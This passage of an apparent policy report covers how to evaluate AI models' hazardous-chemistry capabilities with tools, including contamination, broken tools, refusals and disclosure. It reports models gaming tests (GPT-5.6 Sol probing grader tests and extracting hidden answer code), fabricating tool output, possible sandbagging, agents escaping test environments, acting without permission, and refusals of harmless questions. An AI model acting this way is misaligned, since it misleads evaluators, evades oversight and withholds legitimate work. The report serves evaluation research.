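Even slight contamination can change a conclusion. OpenAI initially reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, just above the 42% median for scientists with PhDs. After further work to remove contamination, o3's score fell below that median.

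BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that a model must answer by searching the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check caught leaks that the original check had missed. The new check found three more leaks for a single agent. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a system of several agents, the check found 11 more. Anthropic blocked those leaks and ran the questions again. The system still answered eight correctly, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%.

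Marking a leaked answer wrong assumes that the model couldn't have found it without the leak, which was false for eight of those 11 questions. Rerunning the question is therefore better for a rule-out claim. These corrections cover only what the first check missed, so they don't show how much leaks would have raised the score without any check.

A blocklist stops leaks only from sites that evaluators know about, so unpublished questions are safer. OpenAI and a partner, Gryphon Scientific, wrote their own questions on practical know-how and never published them, so the modest gain that browsing gave on those questions can't have come from finding the test online.

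Chemistry software can leak answers too. A predictor's training data may include the test reactions, and a database may contain the reference answers. Yu and colleagues trained eight of ChemToolAgent's predictors and kept the test questions out of the training data. They couldn't do this for IBM's two reaction services, whose training data they didn't know. Instead, they argued that the same kind of model, retrained without the test questions, had scored about as well. If IBM's version had been trained on many of the answers, it should have done much better.

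This check is sensible, but with only 50 questions per task, it would probably miss a leak of three or four answers. The argument is also clearer for retrosynthesis than for reaction prediction, where the comparison program was a different model.

Yu and colleagues don't mention the naming tool when they discuss leaks. The tool can look molecules up in PubChem, which is where the test names came from. Any user could do the same, so the lookup is a fair use of a tool, but the score may not predict performance on molecules that PubChem doesn't contain. An evaluator who wants to measure that should test those molecules separately or switch the lookup off.

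Searching can also lower a score when the answer key is wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% and o3 with browsing scored 95.4%. OpenAI found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the key. Experts should therefore review questions where a capable agent disagrees with the key, and apply any correction to every arm.

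### Broken tools

When a tool fails, the agent has to guess or give up, and the result looks like a lack of ability. This seems to happen in one task in Yu and colleagues' study, where the model gets a molecule's systematic name and has to write its structure as SMILES.

| System | Valid structure (%) | Correct structure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bare | 66 | 0 |
| Claude, bare | 70 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, ChemCrow | 18 | 10 |
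| Claude, ChemCrow | 18 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, ChemToolAgent | 100 | 64 |
| Claude, ChemToolAgent | 100 | 68 |

With ChemCrow, both models wrote a valid structure only 18% of the time, far less often than without tools. Two different models are unlikely to get so much worse by the same amount for unrelated reasons, so the tools or the scaffold probably caused the drop. An evaluator who looked only at correct answers would have missed the problem and thought the tools helped a little, because ChemCrow's scores were slightly higher than the bare models'. Better tools could raise the score above 60%.

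A broken tool can also raise a score if the agent invents the missing output. ChatGPT agent invented output when it couldn't install a protein-design program, and o3 had done the same after similar failures. A grader that checks only whether the output looks plausible could count this as a success.

#### Checking the tools before the run

Evaluators can catch many faults in advance by giving each tool inputs with known answers. For example, a naming tool should return CCO for ethanol. A partly broken tool might still get such a common name right, so evaluators should also test long systematic names, malformed inputs and jobs that run close to the time limit. They should run these tests through the agent's own scaffold, with the same permissions and network access, because a program that works on an evaluator's computer may fail there.

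A tool that never works will fail the first check, but an occasional fault is harder to find. If each call fails independently with probability *f*, the chance that *n* checks all pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a tool that fails on 10% of calls, an evaluator needs 29 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A working predictor can still give wrong answers. If its developers report that it is right 78% of the time, it should do about that well in the check. Evaluators should repeat the check after the run, since online services can change without notice.

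#### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can reveal faults that the check missed, such as error messages, empty results, or an output that no tool produced. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so a second model can read them all while people review the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because automated reviewers miss problems, as Anthropic's first BrowseComp check did.

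After fixing a fault, evaluators should repeat every run it affected, including those where the agent succeeded. Repeating only the failures would give the agent extra attempts and raise its score.

If nobody can fix the fault, the result is missing and shouldn't count as zero. Yu and colleagues couldn't get ChemAgent, a rival system, to work in their set-up, so they ran their own agent under ChemAgent's conditions and compared its score with ChemAgent's published one.

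### Refusals

Counting refusals as failures distorts scores more when agents use tools, because a long task gives the model, or a filter monitoring it, many chances to end the run. If every step had an independent 2% chance of ending in a refusal, 45% of 30-step runs would stop early.

When Anthropic compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, later versions scored lower on three tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because they refused more often. A helpful-only version didn't refuse and scored highly. Refusals can also lower scores on harmless questions, as they did for Claude Fable 5 in onepot-Bench.

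Evaluators should report refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 tasks right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 40. Its score is 40% if refusals count as wrong, but it might have scored anything from 40% to 80% if it had attempted every task. It got two thirds of the attempted tasks right, but that rate may not apply to the ones it refused, which could be easier or harder.

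Testing a helpful-only version can narrow that range. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its defences, and the ordinary version shows how well those defences work. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses consistently, its developer might offer it through a controlled service but shouldn't publish its weights.

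A model labeled "helpful-only" may still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Evaluators should therefore measure how often the modified version refuses, and test both versions on some uncontroversial tasks. If the modified version does worse on those, removing the refusals may have damaged its abilities, and its low scores elsewhere are less reassuring.

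Outside evaluators can do this only if developers give them the right version of the model. In early 2025, evaluators mostly had access to models with safeguards. METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Cheating

An agent that can run code may be able to explore the test environment as well as the problem. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

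METR was measuring the model's time horizon, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | The model couldn't have done the task honestly |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | The honest attempts are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given | Cheating shows the same ability as doing the task |

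All three ways of scoring attempts in which a model cheats can misstate its capability. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. Discarding the attempts makes the model look too capable if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains the very wide confidence interval. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it may be unable to do.

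The choice can also change how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, GPT-5.6 Sol can handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

METR considers none of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended less on METR's own measurement than on results supplied by the developer. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change any conclusions.

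Evaluators can treat the results under the strictest and most generous rules as lower and upper estimates. If even the upper estimate is well below the danger threshold, cheating doesn't undermine the rule-out claim. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so any threshold between them would leave the question open.

The upper estimate may be especially far from the truth in chemistry, because an agent that reads the answer file provides no evidence of its chemistry ability. In a cybersecurity test, breaking into the grader at least demonstrates a relevant skill.

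It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. The reference answers and the grader should be on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The instructions should also make clear what is forbidden, partly because METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Crucible Bench, for instance, let agents check their synthesis routes with the grader's validator, which would be cheating in a test that forbade it.

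### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might underperform on purpose, for instance to avoid stricter safeguards. Anthropic looked for this in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. Another model graded the transcripts, and researchers who reviewed the suspicious ones found no explicit case.

Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model had got worse during training. It found eight among about 200, including the three caused by refusals. Refusal rates were very low on two other weapons-related tasks, and their declines have no clear explanation, though Anthropic suspects harmless variation. This method would miss a model that had underperformed consistently from the start, and Anthropic acknowledges that its checks could easily miss subtle, unspoken underperformance.

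In another experiment, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Scores on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring for multiple-choice tests, but a long task with tools may give a model more signs that it is being tested, such as odd file names or websites that don't load.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment during its tests, which involved tools. But neither METR nor Anthropic compared the same model's awareness of testing with and without tools, so it is unclear whether tools make deliberate underperformance more likely.

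### Keeping agents away from real systems

In 2026, some agents under test reached real systems outside the test environment. Anthropic disclosed such cases in July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported others. An agent that leaves the test environment may harm outsiders, and it is no longer doing the task the evaluator meant to measure.

In chemistry, the obvious danger is that an agent contacts a real supplier or starts a real instrument. Telling it not to may not be enough, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission when it wrote code or operated a computer. A test of hazardous chemistry should have no live ordering, and the agent can work with a simulated supplier, simulated instruments and a stored copy of the web.

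Software needs similar treatment. Anthropic's test of ordinary organic chemistry gives the model a command line and package managers, which normally download programs from the internet. An evaluator can store the necessary packages locally instead. Some reaction predictors run on another company's servers, so evaluators need either a local copy of the predictor or a connection limited to that service.

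These precautions make the test less realistic, which can lead it to overstate or understate the agent's capability. A stored copy of the web may lack the page the agent needs. Some of the biology questions on which ChatGPT agent beat o3 depended on information from a single publication, and the agent would probably have failed them without it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording every request for a missing page and adding the relevant pages before a rerun.

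A simulated instrument can return only the results someone has put into it. If it relies on recorded experiments, as the optimisation tasks in Crucible Bench do, an agent gets no credit for a good idea that nobody has tried. But the simulation also leaves out spills, impure materials and ambiguous readings, so success there doesn't show that a person could repeat the work in a laboratory. A simulated supplier that accepts every order also leaves out the checks a real one might make.

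A model may also recognize from a crude simulation that it is being tested. Anthropic found that in a fairly contrived blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 often internally represented that it was in a test, even when it didn't say so.

Evaluators can partly measure how much the stored copy lowers an agent's performance by running the same harmless tasks with live search and with the stored copy. If the agent scores ten points higher with live search, results from the stored copy probably understate its performance on similar hazardous tasks too, although the size of the gap may differ.

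## How to include tools in a hazardous-chemistry evaluation

An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability in chemistry should run the same harmless tasks on the bare model, the model with general tools and the model with chemistry software, then judge the model by its best score. The EU's code of practice and American guidance recommend several parts of this design, though no official text prescribes all of it. The rest follows from how unevenly tools have helped on different chemistry tasks.

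### What official texts ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has the most specific requirements. The Code is voluntary, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting scaffolds and tools. At a minimum, their elicitation must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are testing. It must also match how the companies expect people to use the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

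The requirement to match expected use also covers uses the developer hasn't planned. If the developer knows that people connect similar models to software, and can't rule out the same use of its own, the test has to reflect that use. ChemCrow has been public since 2023, so a signatory would find it hard to justify testing only a bare model on chemistry.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the American standards agency, tells developers to "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" through prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning "or other means". The list doesn't name tools, but the draft also says that if a real attacker could put more effort or resources into the model than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the gap when they interpret the results. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for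 Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), calls the practices voluntary. NIST's guide to benchmark practice, discussed earlier, was also a draft.

Developers make similar promises, but the tests they report are less uniform. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation, which it defines as an intention to test "in a way that does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published tests with the Code's elicitation rules. Only Anthropic had reported using tools in tests that covered chemical and biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the comparison lists tool use only in cybersecurity tests, and for the other five models it found no mention of elicitation.

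### The design in eight steps

The table shows which steps have support in a source and which are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the actor, their skill and the tools they already have | NIST recommends it |
| 2. Sort the tasks by skill | Inferred from the uneven effects of tools |
| 3. Run three arms on every task | Inferred; the European Commission asks only that tool access match likely use |
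| 4. Use proxy tasks on harmless molecules | Vaccaro and colleagues recommend proxies; how far these transfer is mostly inferred |
| 5. Match the budget to the actor | The European Commission and NIST recommend it in general terms |
| 6. Grade with software checks and blinded experts | Liu and colleagues use software checks; combining them with experts is inferred |
| 7. Report every arm and judge by the best | The EU Code asks for scores across settings; judging by the best arm is inferred |
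| 8. Retest when tools improve | The EU Code requires it when a developer adds tools; extending it to other people's software is partly inferred |

#### Steps 1 and 2: the actor and the tasks

NIST recommends that developers write a threat profile before they train a model. The profile should name who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, and where the model could help. The risk assessment should then count only what the model adds to the tools these people already have. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a blog post from a Washington think tank, compares this to a ladder. Every actor starts with some of the rungs in place, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and the model may supply some of the missing ones.

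"A novice" is too vague to design a test around. The EU Code gives a more precise description, but of attackers who might steal a model, not of people who might misuse one for chemistry. Its glossary, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines a non-state attacker as comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code's elicitation rules give no such figures.

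An evaluator might specify two people with undergraduate chemistry, ordinary programming skills, three months and $5,000, and then include only the tools those people could get. The test would include open-source software, which they could install, but not a program that depends on one company's unpublished laboratory data, such as the statistical model in *onepot-Bench 0*.

The next step is to sort the tasks by skill, because the earlier results suggest that a tool's benefit depends on whether it fits the task.

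| Skill | Harmless example | Tool most likely to help | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | State a trend in the periodic table | Search, for obscure facts | Answer key |
| Calculation | Work out which ingredient runs out first | Python | Numerical tolerance |
| Structure handling | Turn a systematic name into SMILES | Naming software | Exact match |
| Route planning | Plan a route to a common flavouring | Retrosynthesis software | Validator, then experts |
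| Outcome prediction | Predict the product of a known reaction | Reaction predictor | Recorded result |
| Troubleshooting | Explain why a harmless reaction failed | Search, possibly | Experts who know the real cause |

Each skill needs its own score, because an average over all six would hide large differences between skills, like those in GPT-4o's results with tools. Each score also needs enough questions to be useful. With 100 questions, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Troubleshooting has the thinnest evidence, because the published results on faulty laboratory procedures come from biology, and nobody knows how much chemistry software helps with it.

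#### Step 3: three arms

The first arm is the bare model, which is still allowed to reason at length. The second adds search and code. The third keeps those tools and adds the chemistry software the actor could get to work, so the difference between the second and third arms' results measures what that software contributes. Crucible Bench couldn't measure this separately because its rerun switched off Python and the chemistry tools together.

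Evaluators have to keep the arms separate. An agent with a command line can often download a free chemistry library, which turns the second arm into the third without anyone noticing. Evaluators can block these downloads in the second arm, or allow them and check the logs. A real user's agent could also download such a library, so evaluators who block the downloads should say so when they report the second arm's score.

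All three arms should use the same model version, questions and grader. Prompts can differ, because an agent may need worked examples that a bare model doesn't, as the Claude agent did on MMLU-Chemistry. Evaluators should tune each arm on separate practice questions.

#### Step 4: harmless proxies and how far they transfer

Evaluators can learn most of what they need from molecules that nobody would misuse, but the results transfer to hazardous ones better for some skills than for others. Calculation and structure handling should transfer almost completely, because a program that calculates molecular weight applies the same rules to every molecule. Recall seems to transfer fairly well too, since the models ranked in almost the same order on the hazard questions in *FUSE* as on its other questions.

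Outcome prediction and route planning are less certain. Predictors are trained on recorded reactions, so they probably do worse on chemistry that is rare in those records. A test based on common medicines could therefore overstate how well the agent would do on less common compounds. The language model may also have gaps, some of them deliberate, since the EU Code lists filtering the training data as a possible safeguard. A model trained without the filtered material could do well on every harmless proxy and still lack something the hazardous task requires.

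Troubleshooting probably transfers least, because it depends on practical details of the particular reaction. Written answers are also a poor guide to laboratory work. According to CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which used different tasks and participants, found that using a model did not significantly help people complete the work.

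When an evaluation is used to rule out a dangerous capability, the proxy task's difficulty matters as much as its resemblance to the real task. NIST wants proxy tasks for testing safeguards to be at least as easy as achieving the harmful outcome, and the same logic applies to testing capability. A model that fails at a proxy no harder than the hazardous task would probably fail at the hazardous task too, but failure at a harder proxy is much weaker evidence of that.

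Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking transfer statistically before relying on it. Researchers would measure how well scores on one harmless task predict scores on similar ones, and use that task as a proxy only if the predictions are good enough, for example if they explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data (a correlation above 0.5). In chemistry, evaluators could test several harmless families of molecules that differ in how often they appear in the literature. If scores fall steeply from the common families to the rare ones, the average across families is weak evidence of performance on an unfamiliar target.

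This check still assumes that hazardous molecules behave like the harmless ones at a similar distance. A government laboratory could test that assumption with a small set of restricted tasks and report only whether the harmless proxies predicted the results. The EU Code already accepts proxy evaluations for classified material.

#### Step 5: budgets

The actor's money and time limit the number of tokens, attempts and tool calls. For the two people with $5,000, a cap of a few dollars per task would be too low if they needed to solve only a handful of tasks. Evaluators can run a subset of questions at several budgets and check whether the score is still rising at the largest one. If it is, the highest score is not yet an estimate of what the actor could reach.

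Such a test isn't especially expensive to run. With 100 questions for each of six skills, and three runs per question in each of three arms, it would take 5,400 runs. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost $10 each on average. At that price, the 5,400 runs would cost $54,000, though the bare runs should cost much less than $10 each. Preparing the software and paying chemists to grade the answers would probably account for most of the total cost.

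#### Step 6: grading

Programs can check most calculations and structures. Liu and colleagues used fixed programs as graders in Crucible Bench because a language model's judgements can be biased. Before release, they confirmed that each program gave full marks to the reference answer. Any evaluator can copy this check with little effort.

A program can also be too strict. In Crucible Bench, a set of synthesis routes earned credit only if it contained the one recorded in a patent. Both DeepSeek models lost more credit for routes that differed from the patent than for routes that were unusable, and some of the differing routes may have been valid. When the purpose is to rule out a capability, rejecting a good answer is more dangerous than accepting a bad one, so chemists should review plausible routes that the program rejected.

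Strict tolerances have a similar effect. For most models, more than half of the wrong values on the calculation tasks were within twice the permitted error. Whether such a near miss matters depends on how the actor would use the number, so evaluators should choose the tolerance based on that use and also report the score at a looser tolerance.

Experts should not know which arm produced an answer. The EU Code's glossary mentions blinding as a way to avoid bias when people label results. A reply that refers to a program's output would reveal its arm, so all answers need to be in the same format before grading. At least two experts should grade an overlapping sample, to show how far their judgements agree.

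#### Step 7: reporting and the best-arm rule

The report should give the score, the number of questions, the refusals and the budget for every arm and skill. The EU Code requires something similar in the confidential report that developers give to the EU's AI Office. According to the copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must explain in that report how they elicited the model and how scores compare across evaluation settings. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

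A rule-out claim should then rest on the best arm for each skill, which means the upper end of every arm's 95% confidence interval must fall below the danger threshold. Running three arms doesn't make a false all-clear more likely under this rule. If one arm's true score is at or above the threshold, the chance that its interval lies entirely below the threshold is about 2.5%, and requiring the other two arms to pass as well can only lower the chance of a false all-clear. The rule is cautious, so it will occasionally produce a false alarm.

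A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough to establish safety, because a small test can easily miss a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend an equivalence test, in which the evaluator decides in advance how large an effect would matter and claims safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size.

#### Step 8: retesting

GPT-4o scored 8% on retrosynthesis with ChemCrow's tools and 42% with ChemToolAgent's. Only the agent around the model had changed, so a rule-out claim based on the older tools would have been out of date within about a year and a half.

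The EU Code partly covers this. A developer must update its report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through "access to additional tools". If the developer made the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. The Code also requires an update when developments undermine the validity of earlier tests, which could happen when somebody else publishes better chemistry software, even if the developer hasn't changed anything.

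Evaluators don't need to rerun all three arms every time. The software-alone score from the four-condition design described earlier is easy to measure with a script. Evaluators could check new programs this way every few months and repeat the third arm when one clearly outperforms the old version or does something the old tools couldn't do at all. The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments might also help to forecast future capabilities. Such forecasts could show how much better the tools would have to get before a model crossed the threshold.

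### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer considers a model potentially dangerous if it can answer at least half of a set of outcome-prediction tasks. The evaluators test it on 200 harmless questions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Arm | Correct (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 22 | 16 to 28 |
| Search and code | 37 | 30 to 44 |
| Chemistry software added | 61 | 54 to 68 |

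The developer's own product offers search and code but no chemistry software. The decision depends entirely on which rule the developer applies:

| Rule | Figure compared with 50% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model only | 22 | Capability ruled out |
| Bare model plus a margin of 15 points | 37 | Capability ruled out |
| Product as deployed | 37 | Capability ruled out |
| Average of the three arms | 40 | Capability ruled out |
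| Best arm | 61 | Capability not ruled out |

Only the best-arm rule shows that someone who connected the chemistry software would cross the threshold. Averaging is a particularly bad rule because adding more weak arms would lower the average further.

Failing to rule out the capability doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Suppose a short script that sends each question straight to the predictor scores 59%. For people who can already run that predictor, the model adds only two points. The developer would then have to find out whether the two people in the threat profile could run the predictor without the model, because if they couldn't, the model might help them a great deal.

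Results below the threshold need care as well. Suppose the software arm had scored 40%, with an interval from 33% to 47%, and the model had therefore passed. If the predictor had timed out in the runs that produced 24 of the 120 wrong answers, the true score could be as high as 52%. The evaluators would have to fix the predictor and repeat those runs before concluding that the model was below the threshold.

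### Three positions on what to test

#### The product as deployed

People who favour testing the product can point out that a release decision is about a product. Its users get a particular set of tools and safeguards, and a test of some other system may not reflect the risk those users create. Testing the product is also realistic and easy to repeat, and developers get credit for safeguards that work. The EU Code partly supports this view, since it requires tests to match the model's expected use.

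But a product's boundaries are hard to draw. Most leading models are available through an interface that lets customers attach their own software. Their deployed versions already include any chemistry program a customer can connect, so a fair test of them needs the third arm. The position makes more sense for a closed chat application, but even there it assumes that nobody will steal the model or get around its safeguards.

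#### The strongest feasible system

An attacker can choose the best available set-up, so the evaluator should too. Of the three positions, this one fits the official texts best. NIST tells evaluators to maximise performance, and the EU Code tells them to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers. It also fits the chemistry evidence, in which a missing tool lowered performance by far more than better prompts seem likely to recover.

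Critics can reply that "feasible" has no natural limit. With enough money and expert help, almost any model might become part of a dangerous system, and most of the danger would then come from the help. A precise description of the actor answers this objection because it limits the tools and the budget. Critics can also reply that a developer might face restrictions because of software that anyone can download and that works nearly as well without the developer's model. This is a good reason to measure what the software does alone, as in the invented example, before deciding how to respond to a high score.

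A more practical worry is that evaluators have to build the kind of system they fear. A model without refusals that is connected to good chemistry software is worth stealing. Testing it on harmless tasks keeps hazardous answers out of the records, but the system itself would still need protection.

#### The bare model plus a margin

The third position is to test the bare model and add a safety margin for everything tools might contribute. This option requires the fewest resources, makes models easy to compare, and doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous agent. A margin can also allow for tools that don't exist yet, which no test can include. The EU Code requires a safety margin that accounts for both under-elicitation and later improvements in capability.

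But nobody knows how large the margin should be, because the bare model's shortfall varies so much between tasks. If the danger threshold is 50%, a margin of 66 points, GPT-4o's shortfall on reaction prediction, would put every model over the threshold, even one that scored zero. A margin of 15 points would have missed the danger in the invented example. Evaluators could estimate the right margin for each model and skill by running the software arm on harmless tasks, but the margin was supposed to save them that work.

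Bare scores can also mislead when developers use one model's safety to argue for another's. Under the EU Code, a developer can skip independent outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model score no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant benchmarks. In Crucible Bench, Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored just below Nemotron-3.5-Lightning without tools but well above it with them, so comparing bare scores would have made Gemma look safer. The Code requires these benchmarks to meet its general standards for evaluations. This should rule out a bare comparison, but only if someone checks that the standards are met.

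To support a rule-out claim in chemistry, evaluators should test the strongest system the actor in question could feasibly use. They should still add a modest margin for what they missed and for future improvements in tools. They also need to test the product itself to find out whether its safeguards work. Testing only the bare model could be enough if it is too weak to follow instructions or call a tool reliably, but few current models are that weak.

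### What outside evaluators need

An outside team can run most of this design without seeing the inside of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning.
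- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words.
- White-box access opens the model fully and allows fine-tuning.

Black-box access is enough to run the three arms if evaluators can query a helpful-only version of the model with the safety filters off, connect their own tools, keep the model's reasoning from one call to the next, and send enough queries for thousands of tests. The model version must not change during the evaluation. If the actor could fine-tune the model, for instance because its weights are public, the evaluators need to be able to fine-tune it too.

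Time is often the tightest limit. The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A chemistry team has to install and check the software, tune three arms, run them, read transcripts and repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Unless the team prepares the software and questions before it gets access to the model, 20 days looks tight for this work and a week looks impossible.

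The Code also requires developers to provide enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially. Developers must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. This helps prevent them from training their next model on the questions, even by accident.

Developers have legitimate reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators deeper access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model. They think developers can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, and activity logs. That seems plausible for black-box access, where the model never leaves the developer's servers.

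The Code asks developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Outside teams could then repeat the third arm as chemistry software improves, which the developer may have little incentive to do.

### What to leave unpublished

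A public report should let readers judge whether the test was good enough without helping anyone build the system it tested. CSIS suggests that developers disclose enough for an audit but not "instructions that would enable misuse". For chemistry, the public version can include:

- the description of the actor and the danger threshold
- the kinds of tools in each arm, and the budget
- the score, interval and refusal rate for every arm and skill
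- examples of the harmless tasks
- the faults the evaluators found and how they handled them

The evaluators should withhold any restricted tasks and answers, the methods they used to remove refusals, and experts' corrections of the model's mistakes on hazardous subjects. They should also withhold the exact configuration of the best software arm. Even if every task was harmless, a list of the programs that worked best together, with the prompts that made them work, would mean an attacker didn't have to search for them. The evaluators should keep most of the harmless questions private too, so that later models can't learn the answers in training.

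A developer can use secrecy to hide a weak test, so somebody independent needs to see the full record. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the developer's report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and can ask for more samples of the outputs. The public gets a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. NIST similarly suggests that developers may share sensitive details only with the appropriate national security authorities.

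Outside evaluators also need some freedom to publish. Under the Code, a developer normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. A developer could misuse that exception to withhold an embarrassing score. But the score for each arm is rarely the dangerous part of a report, so evaluators can usually publish it on time and keep the configuration private.

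Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that government institutes keep a restricted register of planned studies. Before testing begins, evaluators would file the threshold, the study arms and the decision rule in the register. Reviewers could then confirm that nobody had dropped the software arm after seeing its score, even if the public never learns which software it used.
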